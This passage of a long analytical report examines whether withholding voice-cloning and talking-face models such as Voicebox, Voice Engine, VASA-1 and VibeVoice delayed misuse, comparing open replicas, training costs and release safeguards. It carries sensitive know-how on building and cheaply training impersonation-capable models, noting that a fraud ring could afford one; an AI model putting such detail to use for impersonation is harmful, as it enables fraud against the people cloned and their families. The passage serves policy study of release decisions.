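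Eskimez and colleagues at Microsoft built their own Voicebox from Meta's paper to make that comparison. Its word error rate was 2.1 percent and its similarity score was 0.658, very close to Meta's published 1.9 percent and 0.662, although the test clips differed. Microsoft had apparently replicated Voicebox within a year, at about equal quality and without Meta's weights or code. Microsoft didn't release its version either, so the public gained nothing from it directly.

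Liu's *VALL-E 2* post for Microsoft Research Asia called the model "purely a research project" with no current plans for a product or wider public access. Microsoft's *E2 TTS* page says almost exactly the same. Both mention impersonation and say that a version for real-world speakers should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval. Neither gives misuse as the reason for withholding the model, and "no current plans" left Microsoft free to change its mind, as it did with its later gated product, MAI-Voice-2.

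Once again, the paper described the method in detail, including the size of the network, 335 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the training settings. It also showed that 50,000 hours of public audiobooks were enough for a word error rate of 2.0 percent and a similarity of 0.675. Training first on 200,000 hours of Microsoft's private recordings improved these results only slightly, to 1.9 percent and 0.708. Microsoft had removed the most awkward parts of Voicebox, which made a withheld model of this quality much easier for others to build.

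### F5-TTS releases the weights

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with members at the University of Cambridge and a research institute of the carmaker Geely, took up the design almost immediately. In *F5-TTS*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) first rebuilt E2 TTS. Their version imitated voices very well but trained slowly and sometimes produced speech that didn't match the text. In a trial with smaller models and Mandarin speech, it failed on 7 percent of the test sentences throughout training.

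The F5-TTS paper traces the problem to how E2 TTS mixes text and sound from the start. In F5-TTS, a small separate network processes the text before it is combined with the sound.

They also changed how the finished model spends its steps. The early steps from noise to speech settle which words go where, and the later ones add detail. F5-TTS therefore takes smaller steps early on. If u is the share of steps completed, the position on the path is

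t = 1 − cos(πu / 2)

The model covers only 29 percent of the path in the first half of its steps. This schedule lowered the word error rate from 2.84 to 2.41 percent and raised similarity from 0.62 to 0.66, without retraining. It also works on other flow-matching models.

F5-TTS has 335.8 million parameters, about as many as Voicebox and E2 TTS. The team trained it on roughly 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech from Emilia, a public dataset, for over a week on eight A100 processors. That is at least

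8 processors × 7 days × 24 hours = 1,344 processor-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the final training run cost about $2,700, or about $5,400 at $4. These figures exclude salaries, storage and earlier experiments. Still, many university laboratories and a fraud ring with a competent engineer could afford such a run.

The team also trained a model less than half the size on only 585 hours of public speech recordings. After about 320 processor-hours on newer H100s, it had a word error rate of 2.2 percent and a voice similarity score of 0.60. Eskimez and colleagues had scored the original VALL-E at 0.50 on nearly the same test. By late 2024, a small team with about a hundredth of VALL-E's training data could build a model that imitated voices better.

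Chen, Niu and colleagues released their code and weights, including those of the rebuilt E2 TTS. In their ethics statement, they warned about impersonation and called for watermarks and a detector, but they released the model without waiting for either. F5-TTS can produce ten seconds of speech in about 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer gaming card, whereas Tortoise had been far too slow for a live conversation.

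### How close the open model came

Chen, Niu and colleagues set their results beside published scores for the withheld models:

| | Announced | Weights public | Word error rate | Similarity | Similarity of real recordings in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | June 2023 | No | 1.9% | 0.662 | 0.754 |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | No | 2.44% | 0.643 | 0.754 |
| F5-TTS | October 2024 | Yes | 2.42% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
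| E2 TTS, rebuilt by the F5-TTS team | October 2024 | Yes | 2.84% | 0.72 | 0.69 |

These numbers are less comparable than they look. The tests of the withheld and open models used different selections of clips from the same audiobook collection, and real recordings scored 0.754 on one selection and 0.69 on the other. The word error rates also depend on the speech recognizer used. VALL-E 2's 2.44 percent comes from a later paper by some of its developers, whose original paper reported 1.5 percent with a different recognizer. When Chen, Niu and colleagues switched to the kind of recognizer Meta had used, F5-TTS's error rate fell from 2.42 to 2.09 percent.

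Microsoft's rebuilt Voicebox allows a better comparison, because Eskimez and colleagues tested it on almost the same clips as F5-TTS and with the same kind of recognizer. It had a word error rate of 2.1 or 2.2 percent and a similarity score of 0.658 or 0.667, depending on the training data. F5-TTS scored 2.09 percent and 0.66, so the two are practically equal on these measures. The rebuilt E2 TTS made more mistakes but came closer to the speaker's voice. An impersonator might well prefer it, since they can generate a sentence several times and keep the best attempt.

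The replication lag, measured to the release of open weights of about equal quality, was therefore about 16 months for Voicebox and about four months for VALL-E 2 and E2 TTS. Voicebox's lag falls to about 13 months if more word errors are acceptable. CosyVoice, an open-weight Chinese model whose paper appeared in July 2024, also scored 0.66 on similarity in Chen, Niu and colleagues' test, but it got 3.59 percent of words wrong.

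Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox probably delayed people who needed downloadable weights of this quality by about sixteen months at most. That figure assumes Meta would otherwise have released the model the day it announced it. People content with Tortoise or a commercial service did not have to wait for F5-TTS.

The delay would probably have been longer if Meta had also kept the method secret. Microsoft used Meta's paper to design a simpler version of Voicebox, and the Shanghai team used Microsoft's paper to fix E2 TTS. Neither group needed the earlier model's weights. There had been enough public audiobooks to train on all along, and the computing cost was modest, so small teams in 2023 may mainly have lacked a design simple enough to get working.

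### Open voice cloning in 2026

F5-TTS was still well behind the best closed system when it came out. Seed-TTS, a family of models from the Chinese company ByteDance, was trained on several million hours of speech and imitated voices more closely. The comparison by Kim and colleagues showed that the open-weight Raon-OpenTTS-1B had nearly closed that gap by 2026.

Large companies now release such models themselves. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, which can clone a voice from about three seconds of speech. VALL-E needed the same amount when Microsoft withheld it three years earlier.

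## OpenAI's Voice Engine, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft and Meta described how their voice cloners worked but did not release the models. OpenAI, by contrast, built Voice Engine into products that anyone could use, but published only a brief account of how it worked and withheld one function, copying a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI opened that function to approved business customers in December 2025, about three years after it first built the model.

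### One function of a model already in use

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested the prototype internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. From the summer of 2023, it demonstrated the technology to policymakers. In GZERO Media's *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, a commentator recalls reading a paragraph aloud at a small meeting around that time and soon hearing a very convincing copy of their own voice over the loudspeakers, speaking sentences they had never said.

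In September 2023 OpenAI used Voice Engine for spoken conversations in ChatGPT. On November 6, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company added speech to its API, which lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software. Users of both products could choose only from preset voices.

OpenAI cloned each of the API's six preset voices from a 15-second sample recorded by a professional actor. OpenAI says the model learns which sounds different kinds of speakers are likely to make by training on recordings paired with transcripts. To clone a voice, it turns random noise into speech step by step, much as Voicebox does. The public product and the withheld one therefore ran on the same model and differed mainly in who chose the recording.

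By November 2023, OpenAI had a running service, paying customers and a model that accepted new voices, so it is easier than usual to imagine what it gave up by withholding voice cloning. Letting customers upload their own samples would probably have taken little extra engineering but a lot of extra policing.

OpenAI kept the restriction when it changed models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handles text and sound in one network and can in principle speak in many voices. OpenAI limited its audio to preset voices too, "consistent with our cautious approach to releasing Voice Engine". Enforcing this limit is harder than leaving out an upload button, because the model receives the user's voice during a conversation and could copy it. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally and unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI added a program that stops the output when the voice strays from the approved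 one.

### The partners and their terms

In late 2023 OpenAI began to let a small group of partners create custom voices. It announced this on March 29, 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, which describes five of the partners. Among them, Age of Learning, an education company, made voice-overs for children. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox, a communication app, offered distinctive voices to people who cannot speak.

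Perhaps the most persuasive use of Voice Engine was at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island, where doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. They used the audio from a video she had made for a school project, which would not have been enough for a system that needed an hour of clean studio speech.

The partners accepted several conditions:

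- They could not impersonate a person or organization without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They needed explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
- They had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.
- They could not build ways for individual users to create their own voices.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace recordings back to Voice Engine, and it monitored how partners used the model. The ban on user-made voices probably mattered most. Without it, a partner could have turned its app into a public voice-cloning service, and OpenAI would have withheld very little.

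OpenAI said a broad release should come with two further safeguards. The first would verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service. The second, a "no-go voice list", would detect and block new voices that sounded too much like prominent people. If someone got past the consent check, the list would be a second defense for politicians and celebrities, whose recordings are widely available. It would not stop a fraudster from cloning a private person's voice to call that person's family.

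A test with partners can show whether the voices are useful and the terms workable. It reveals much less about fraud, because the people most likely to commit it are not among the partners. AIwire (2024) called OpenAI's openness about misuse an encouraging start but expected the real challenges to appear only once the general public had the technology. The GZERO Media commentator thought the test unnecessary because fraudulent robocalls imitating President Biden had already made the risks plain.

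### What the public could already use in March 2024

When OpenAI announced the preview, several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some to anyone who wanted it, according to *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), an Associated Press story in Fortune. One of them, ElevenLabs, had opened its service in January 2023. Tortoise had been free to download for almost two years, and people had been able to fine-tune it for a year.

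BTW Media's *OpenAI’s Voice Engine synthetic voices on hold* names two newer open packages, XTTS-v2 and OpenVoice. The start-up Coqui released the weights of XTTS-v2 in November 2023. The model copied a voice from about six seconds of speech, less than half of what Voice Engine needed, and worked in more than a dozen languages. Coqui built it on Tortoise but made it far faster, and on a good graphics card it could start speaking almost immediately. The license prohibited commercial use, which would deter businesses more than fraudsters. Coqui announced in January 2024 that it was closing, but people could still use and share the weights.

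The company MyShell and researchers at several universities, including MIT, described OpenVoice in December 2023 and had released its code and weights by early January 2024. An ordinary speech model first generates the sentence in a stock voice, with whatever accent and emotion the user selects. A converter then changes the tone of that voice to match the sample. This gives the user a lot of control, but the result does not reproduce the target's own accent or rhythm, which people who know the target might notice even if a stranger might not.

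It's hard to say how much better Voice Engine was, because OpenAI gave no word error rate or similarity score in either of its 2024 posts, and outsiders could not test the cloning. Open models matched Meta's Voicebox on those scores only in October 2024, so Voice Engine may well have been more convincing than either package. But a fraudster needs only an adequate clone, and anyone who could install a program or pay for a subscription could already make one with these tools.

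### How long the restraint could have delayed misuse

OpenAI would very likely have offered cloning as a hosted service, as it did with the preset voices, so withholding it could delay only misusers who accept a traceable account. How long it could delay them depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have opened the function:

| Assumed release of cloning | First hosted substitute | Longest possible delay |
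|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | January 2023 | 1 to 3 months |
| November 2023 | Already available | 0 |
| March 2024 | Already available | 0 |

The first row favors OpenAI. The company had an internal prototype in late 2022 but did not launch a product based on it until September 2023. November 2023 is a more realistic date, and ElevenLabs had been open for ten months by then.

The delays would be longer if OpenAI had instead planned to post the weights, as it did in September 2022 with its speech recognizer, Whisper. Someone who found Tortoise too slow or too crude could then have had Voice Engine in late 2022, so withholding it would have delayed them by about a year, until XTTS-v2 came out. If the delay is counted from March 2024, it is zero for anyone satisfied with XTTS-v2 and at most about six months for anyone who needed a model as good as F5-TTS. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest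 that it considered releasing the weights.

OpenAI gave its rivals less help than Microsoft and Meta did. Its posts don't reveal the model's size, the amount of training data or the settings, and OpenAI didn't explain even roughly how the model worked until June 2024. This secrecy seems to have delayed rivals only slightly. Microsoft had shown in January 2023 that three seconds of speech could be enough to clone a voice, and Coqui had a working open model to build on.

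The table treats a start-up's website as an adequate substitute for a function inside ChatGPT, which had a much larger audience, and that difference may have mattered. A teenager who wanted to embarrass a classmate might have tried a button in an app already on their phone without ever searching for a cloning service. BTW Media also thought it would be significant if OpenAI made cloning widely available, even though the open packages existed. For casual misuse of that kind, the delay could have been longer than the dates imply. However, there is no good evidence on how many people would have used the button but not looked for a cloning service, and ElevenLabs was not hard to find.

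### Custom Voices

A year after the preview, developers still could not use their own custom voices. In March 2025 OpenAI released new speech models and said in *Introducing our next generation audio models* that it was exploring ways to allow custom voices that met its safety standards. The Decoder observed that GPT-4o's broader abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine by then.

OpenAI added the withheld function to its API as Custom Voices on December 15, 2025, for "eligible customers", according to its changelog. A week later, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) referred to "broader access", so a few customers may have had it earlier. Salama gave safe use as the reason for limiting access. Custom Voices launched more than 20 months after the partner preview and ran on newer models, so OpenAI did not release the Voice Engine model itself for cloning. The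 API's older speech models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, are presumably the ones based on Voice Engine. OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 6, 2027, according to its list of retirements.

As of September 2026, customers still have to ask the sales team whether they are eligible, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). An approved customer then needs two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, declaring that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second recording is the voice sample to be copied, which can last up to 60 seconds. The limit was 30 seconds in an earlier version of the rules, OpenAI's *Text to speech*. OpenAI rejects the sample if its speaker doesn't match the one in the first recording.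 An organization can make at most 20 voices this way.

The fixed sentence blocks the simplest abuse, because a victim's voicemail greeting or holiday video will not contain it. Someone could try to forge the sentence with another voice cloner, and OpenAI doesn't say how well its check would detect that. But a person with a cloner good enough to fool the check has little need for OpenAI's. The cap of 20 makes it impractical for a customer to run a cloning service for thousands of its own users, much as the ban on user-made voices did in 2024. OpenAI also excludes voice creation from Zero Data Retention, its option for customers who don't want their data stored, which presumably makes misuse easier to trace.

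These rules also exclude some of the people whose needs made the best case for the technology. The patient whose voice was recreated from a school project recording had lost her fluent speech, and someone in her position might be unable to read the required sentence aloud. OpenAI may make exceptions privately, but its developer guide doesn't describe any.

OpenAI proposed two safeguards in 2024, a speaker check and a list of barred prominent voices. The speaker check is clearly in place, but the guide doesn't mention the list. OpenAI had called for the list in any "broad deployment", and it may not regard a service for selected customers as broad.

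OpenAI has been much freer with voices that don't copy a specific person. According to its *Changelog*, on October 16, 2026, it let all API customers create a voice by describing it, for example as a warm adult voice with a raspy texture and an unhurried pace.

| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a text description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create one | Eligible customers | All API customers |
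| Recording of the speaker's consent | Required | Not needed |
| Limit per organization | 20 | 100 |
| Documented launch | December 2025 | October 2026 |

A description contains far less information about a person than even a few seconds of their speech. A user could still try to describe a celebrity, so OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. It also bans children's voices and warns that two customers may end up with similar voices. An invented voice could resemble a real person's by accident, but a fraudster could not easily make one sound like a chosen victim.

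By the time OpenAI opened Custom Voices, its access restrictions could no longer do much to delay misuse elsewhere. Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS with downloadable weights the following month. By September 2026, Google's *Voice replication* also documented a cloning function for developers. OpenAI's rules can still keep its own service from becoming another convenient source of fakes.

### Caution, business and publicity

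OpenAI said it withheld Voice Engine because generating speech that resembles real people carries serious risks, which were "especially top of mind in an election year". It wanted the small test to inform its decision about a wider release. It also wanted people to understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not", and it called for four changes in society, starting with an end to voice passwords for bank accounts. The availability of substitutes doesn't refute this argument, because OpenAI did not claim that its restraint would keep criminals from cloning voices, and a warning from one supplier among many can still be useful.

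OpenAI's behavior also fits that explanation fairly well. It limited ChatGPT to preset voices six months before it announced the preview, applied the same limit to GPT-4o, and included a consent check when it sold the function. The election can't have been the whole reason for the delay, since OpenAI waited another 13 months after the vote.

Some evidence points to a commercial motive. Fortune reported that OpenAI applied to register Voice Engine as a trademark ten days before the announcement, and inferred that the company probably wanted to enter the market for voice assistants. But a company can plan to sell something and still worry about selling it too early. If OpenAI was only waiting for a good moment, it is odd that it left custom voices to the start-ups for so long. Another business reason seems more likely to me to be part of the explanation. GPT-4o came out about six weeks after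 the announcement, and OpenAI may have had little interest in finishing a cloning product around a model it was about to replace.

Publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the decision to withhold the model. A company that shows off a powerful product it will not yet sell gets attention at little risk, and Fortune noted that OpenAI had just handled Sora, its video generator, in a similar way. The March post, with its schoolchildren, health workers and recovering patient, was partly an advertisement. But by then OpenAI had already withheld voice cloning from the public for more than a year, which earned it hardly any attention.

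Caution therefore seems the most likely reason OpenAI restricted the function until the spring of 2024. The most likely reasons it stayed restricted until the end of 2025 seem to be a mix of caution and low priority. OpenAI never said what partner test result would have led it to release the function sooner or abandon it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test changed its plans.

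## Microsoft's VASA-1 talking-face model

In April 2024, just over two weeks after OpenAI announced its test of Voice Engine, Microsoft researchers described their talking-face model, VASA-1, in a detailed paper. Microsoft did not release the model. Seven months later, a team at another company released an open system with a similar design. Microsoft began offering VASA-1 to customers as a hosted service 19 months after the paper.

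### Separating the face from its movement

VASA-1's encoders produce four separate descriptions of a picture: three-dimensional appearance, identity, head position and all facial movement together. They are kept separate so that the description of a movement fits any face.

Training keeps the descriptions separate by swapping them between two frames, A and B, from a video of one person. The program redraws A with B's facial movement, and B with A's head position. Both results should show the person with A's head position and B's expression, so training penalizes any difference between them. Training also transfers one person's movements to somebody else and uses face recognition to check that the second person still looks like themselves.

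A second, much smaller network can then learn from thousands of speakers how faces move during speech. Xu and colleagues take the movement m from a real video, add noise to it, and train the network F to recover the original from the noisy version and the sound. Training reduces the average of

| m − F(noisy m, sound) |²

To animate a photograph, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in 50 steps. The program also compares what the network predicts with and without the sound, and exaggerates the difference:

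result = F(with sound) + 0.5 · [F(with sound) − F(without sound)]

This ties the lips more closely to the speech, enough that VASA-1 scores higher than real videos on the usual automatic measure of lip synchronization (7.96 to 7.19). The gap probably reflects the measure's limits more than any flaw in the videos.

The system is fast because this network produces only movements, while the decoder produces the images. It generates 40 frames a second on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, after an initial delay of 0.17 seconds. The user can also set the direction of the gaze, the distance from the camera and, within limits, the emotion.

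### What Microsoft held back and what it published

Microsoft cited misuse as its reason for caution in an announcement that The Stack dates to April 15. The company said it had "no plans to release an online demo, API, product, additional implementation details" or anything related until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and legally. Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* gives the full statement and quotes Kevin Surace, chair of the authentication company Token, who thought open-source software would make such tools impossible to regulate.

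The word "additional" matters, because the paper already contained a lot. The face encoders and decoder have about 200 million parameters and the movement network about 29 million, so all of VASA-1 is smaller than the voice cloner F5-TTS. The roughly ten days of training used four RTX A6000 cards:

4 cards × 10 days × 24 hours = 960 processor-hours

That is less than F5-TTS needed, and on weaker processors. Even at $2 per processor-hour, the final training run would have cost about $1,900.

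Xu and colleagues trained the encoders and decoder on VoxCeleb2, a public collection of videos showing about 6,000 people. For the movement network they added videos of about 3,500 people that they had gathered themselves. Outsiders lacked this private collection, but an experiment in the paper suggests that they could manage without it. The team retrained the movement network on a tenth of the data, 50,000 clips of two to ten seconds, which is at most about 140 hours of video. The table shows the results on one-minute recordings, with SadTalker, an earlier open system, for comparison:

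| | Lip synchronization (higher is better) | Amount of head movement | Distance from real video (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SadTalker (open) | 5.50 | 0.252 | 214.5 |
| VASA-1, a tenth of the data | 7.99 | 0.229 | 147.4 |
| VASA-1, all the data | 7.96 | 0.316 | 105.9 |
| Real videos | 7.19 | 0.405 | 29.3 |

With a tenth of the data, VASA-1 still clearly beat SadTalker and two other earlier methods on lip synchronization and video quality. Xu and colleagues also claim an advantage in the intensity of movement, but in their own results SadTalker's heads moved slightly more. The experiment left the encoders and decoder unchanged, so it shows only that the movement network needs little data.

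Microsoft also trained a detector that distinguished VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8 percent accuracy. Like Meta's detector for Voicebox, it was tested on output from the same model that produced its training data.

### Open systems before and after VASA-1

Talking-face models existed before VASA-1. SadTalker, presented in 2023, also needs only a photograph and a recording. It predicts lip movements, blinks and head positions separately, which tends to look stiffer than VASA-1's combined approach. AniPortrait followed in March 2024, also with public code, but its lip movements matched the sound much less closely than SadTalker's.

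In February 2024 Alibaba researchers had described EMO, which generates video frames directly from the photograph and the sound, with impressive results but slowly. Alibaba published the paper without the code, but this method, too, soon reached the public through another team. *Hallo* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adopted EMO's basic approach that June. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, built its model on the open image generator Stable Diffusion, trained it on about 109 hours of filtered video using eight A100 processors, and released it.

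Hallo's videos looked more realistic than SadTalker's on all three test datasets. Its lip synchronization was slightly worse than SadTalker's on one of them, although the paper calls it superior. The team listed rapid movements and computing speed as problems and did not consider the model ready for real-time use.

LivePortrait solved the speed problem but did not use sound. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LivePortrait*, released the weights and the code for running the model in July. Most of the team worked at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The system descends from the First Order Motion Model and likewise copies movement from a video of somebody else. It finds a set of points on the photographed face, c, and moves them to new positions

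x = s · (cR + δ) + t

where R turns the head, δ changes the expression, s makes the face larger or smaller, and t shifts it. The points c come from the photograph and the other four quantities from the video. LivePortrait needs 12.8 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 4090, or about 78 frames a second, almost twice VASA-1's speed. Someone impersonating another person on a video call has a face of their own to supply the movement, so for that purpose LivePortrait may have been an adequate substitute within three months.

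*JoyVASA* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), released in November 2024 by a team mostly at the Chinese company JD Health, added speech input to LivePortrait. The team kept LivePortrait's trained encoders and decoder and trained a new network to generate R, δ, s and t from speech, an idea they describe as "akin to" VASA-1's. They needed one A800 processor and 5,578 video clips, though some lasted several minutes. Microsoft had withheld VASA-1's large face model and small movement network, but Kuaishou's release of LivePortrait made the face model unnecessary, and Microsoft's own paper explained how to build the movement network.

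JoyVASA did not match VASA-1 in every respect. It handled large head turns badly because LivePortrait did. On one test, JoyVASA's videos were 18 percent closer to real ones than Hallo's, but its lip-synchronization score was 22 percent lower. On another, its lip synchronization was slightly better than Hallo's, but its picture quality was worse. Cao and colleagues left real-time speed to future work.

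Ditto, from the Chinese company Ant Group, reached real-time speed from sound. Its code and weights were public by early 2025.

### How long others took

| What became openly available | System | Time after VASA-1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-driven video from one photograph | SadTalker | Already available |
| More realistic speech-driven video, but slow | Hallo | 2 months |
| Faster than VASA-1, but driven by video | LivePortrait | Under 3 months |
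| Movement model based on VASA-1's design | JoyVASA | 7 months |
| Real-time video driven by speech | Ditto | About 9 months |

The table has no row for equal quality, because outsiders could not run VASA-1 beside their own models. VASA-1 and Hallo can be compared indirectly through SadTalker, because one team tested it against VASA-1 and another tested it against Hallo, using clips from the same collection. *Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs* (2026) reports that VASA-1's lip-synchronization score was 27 percent higher than SadTalker's and its distance from real video was 41 percent lower. In the other test, Hallo's lip-synchronization score was 2 percent lower than SadTalker's and its distance from real video was 15 percent lower. The teams prepared the clips differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but Hallo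 was probably well behind VASA-1. The 2026 paper also describes a new model that roughly equals VASA-1 on lip synchronization and produces better video. The paper appeared 26 months after VASA-1, but a paper alone would not give a misuser a model to run.

If Microsoft had released VASA-1's weights in April 2024, people who wanted real-time video driven by speech would have had a model for it up to nine months before Ditto. The release would have helped people who needed VASA-1's full quality even more, but not those for whom SadTalker was good enough.

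Microsoft would more likely have released VASA-1 through a hosted service. It already had one for talking avatars, which *Azure AI Speech announces public preview of text to speech avatar* (Ma, 2023) had announced five months earlier. Customers had to register, and a custom avatar required a video recording of the actor. If Microsoft had added VASA-1 to that service under similar rules, few fraudsters would have used it. Any who were willing to use a commercial service could also have used D-ID, an Israeli company that had been selling talking photographs since 2022. If a hosted service was the alternative, withholding VASA-1 mainly delayed legitimate customers.

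### VASA-1 becomes a product

Microsoft first offered VASA-1 to the public in a form that could not imitate a chosen person. In September 2025 it added animated faces to voice conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* reports, citing a post on Copilot's Discord server, that the feature used VASA-1. According to Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, users could choose among 40 preset faces, which the company deliberately made look drawn rather than photographic. OpenAI similarly offered Voice Engine with preset voices. Microsoft limited the trial to some adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, and capped their time on it.

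In November 2025, Microsoft began offering the function it had withheld, animating a photograph of the user's choice. A Microsoft employee writing as DONGLI (2025) announced a public preview of Photo Avatar, "powered by Microsoft Research's VASA-1 model", in *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry*. Developers could use 30 ready-made faces or have a custom one made from a single image. Gulf Air, Bahrain's national airline, used the avatars in staff training.

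During the preview, customers had to apply for access to custom avatars, and Microsoft set up each one by hand. If the photograph showed a real person, that person had to read a statement of consent on video, but an invented face required no video.

In June 2026 Microsoft let customers create custom avatars themselves. Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) says this takes hours, whereas the manual process took weeks. But the manual process had also given staff a chance to notice a suspicious photograph. The announcement doesn't explain how the new process distinguishes a real person's picture from an invented one.

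Microsoft had said it would wait until it was certain the technology would be used responsibly. It did not mention that condition when it announced Photo Avatar, so outsiders can't tell what had changed beyond the product's safeguards.

Microsoft has not published the weights, but it has continued to use the model in research. *VASA-3D* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses VASA-1 to generate many views and expressions from one photograph, then trains a three-dimensional head on them. Viewers can look at the talking head from different angles, at up to 75 frames a second. The project page offers no download of the VASA-3D model either.

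### Open talking-face models in 2026

People can now choose among many open models. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a collection of fake videos for testing detectors, includes videos made with Ditto, JoyVASA, Hallo, AniPortrait and SadTalker, among others. It also uses EDTalk, which matches the face's expression to the emotion in the voice, and FLOAT, which generates movement by flow matching, the method behind Voicebox. VASA-1's main abilities, including real-time speed and expressive movement, are therefore available in open models. Most of these models animate only the head and shoulders, while general video generators can show a real person's whole body in an invented scene.

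The open models are still unreliable. For *TalkingHeadBench*, Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 8,000 videos, mostly with open models, and discarded about 63 percent because they had visible flaws or detectors recognized them too easily. They discarded 42 percent of Hallo's videos and about 60 percent of LivePortrait's. This unreliability is a serious problem on a live call, but less so for someone preparing a recorded message, who can try again.

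The remaining videos could be hard to detect. Xiong and colleagues set one of the best detectors, TALL, to raise a false alarm on only one real video in a thousand. It caught 98 percent of the fakes made with EMOPortraits, an open model, when it had been trained on other videos from that model, but only 40 percent when it had not. Detectors thus benefit from training on examples of each new model's output, and by withholding VASA-1, Microsoft also kept outside researchers from generating such examples.

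## Microsoft's VibeVoice, released and then withdrawn

In August 2025 Microsoft published the weights of VibeVoice, a model that can copy the voices of up to four people and generate 90 minutes of conversation between them. Microsoft had withheld its voice cloner VALL-E 2 14 months earlier. About ten days after releasing VibeVoice, Microsoft removed the code and the larger of its two versions because of misuse. By then volunteers had copies of both, and people could still download them a year later.

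### What VibeVoice does

Microsoft designed VibeVoice to make podcasts. The user supplies a script and a voice sample for each speaker, and the model produces the whole conversation, including pauses, breaths and changes of speaker. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVoice*, explain how it manages such long recordings. The codec in the original VALL-E produces 75 rows of codes per second, so 90 minutes of speech would fill 405,000 rows, too many for the model to take into account at once. VibeVoice compresses each second into 7.5 steps:

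90 × 60 × 7.5 = 40,500 steps

The smaller VibeVoice model can handle about 65,000 steps, which leaves room for the script and the voice samples.

At each step, a language model (Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5) processes the samples, the script and the speech so far. A small network then turns random noise into a list of 64 numbers, z, and a decoder turns z into about an eighth of a second of sound, y. Before the next step, another network, trained on speech recognition, extracts the wording from that sound. The model continues from a combination of the two:

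p = A · z + B · S(y)

Here S(y) is the extracted wording, and A and B are matrices learned in training. This feedback helps the model track its position in the script. In a test on podcasts of up to 12 minutes, it lowered the word error rate from 6.2 to 1.8 percent but made the voices slightly less similar to the speakers' own.

Peng and colleagues also had 24 people listen to eight two-person podcasts from each of several systems and rate them from 1 to 5:

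| | Average rating | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame CSM (open-weight) | 2.89 | 2.66% | 0.685 |
| Higgs Audio V2 (open-weight) | 2.99 | 5.94% | 0.543 |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha (hosted) | 3.40 | 2.39% | 0.623 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (hosted) | 3.66 | 1.73% | – |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | 3.54 | 1.11% | 0.548 |
| VibeVoice-7B | 3.76 | 1.29% | 0.692 |

The larger model, VibeVoice-7B, also called VibeVoice-Large, was much more pleasant to listen to than the open models, and about as good as Google's. But it copied voices only slightly better than Sesame CSM, which anyone could already download. On a standard test with short clips, the smaller VibeVoice model scored 0.689 for similarity and got 3.0 percent of words wrong, while F5-TTS, open since 2024, had scored 0.671 and 2.0 percent. VibeVoice therefore added little for an impersonator who needed only a few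 sentences, but it added more for someone who wanted to fake a long interview.

### Ten days online

Microsoft released VibeVoice on August 25, 2025, according to the log on its GitHub page for the project, *VibeVoice* (2025). It released the large model's weights on August 26. Two days later it added a script that let people try the smaller model on Google's servers through a web browser.

On September 4, Microsoft deleted the GitHub page and removed the large model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. That same day, a volunteer posted copies of the models and a copy of the code from about two days earlier. The removal date comes from the notes to this backup, also called *VibeVoice* (2025). On Hugging Face, a discussion titled "The github repo is deleted" drew 30 replies, and another user asked where the large model had gone.

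On September 5 Microsoft restored the GitHub page without the code and added a notice. The company said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that responsible use of AI was one of its guiding principles.

On September 6 the volunteer announced that unofficial code for further training was coming. Microsoft had listed training code among its plans but had not released any. The volunteers' version of the project, vibevoice-community (2025), later added the unofficial code, which let users adapt the model to a new language or a particular voice. Within months of the withdrawal, the public could do more with VibeVoice than Microsoft had originally allowed.

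The sources disagree slightly about the order of events. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a later copy of the whole family of models, dates Microsoft's removal to September 5 and the upload of the large model by a user called aoi-ot to September 4. The removal date may come from Microsoft's notice. Either way, the large model was officially available for at most ten days, and people who missed it waited at most a day for a copy.

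That is far shorter than the replication lags for models that developers never released. Open weights about as good as Voicebox took 16 months, because other teams had to work out a design and train a model. Training even the smaller VibeVoice model took Microsoft about 170 hours on 64 processors:

64 processors × 170 hours = 10,880 processor-hours

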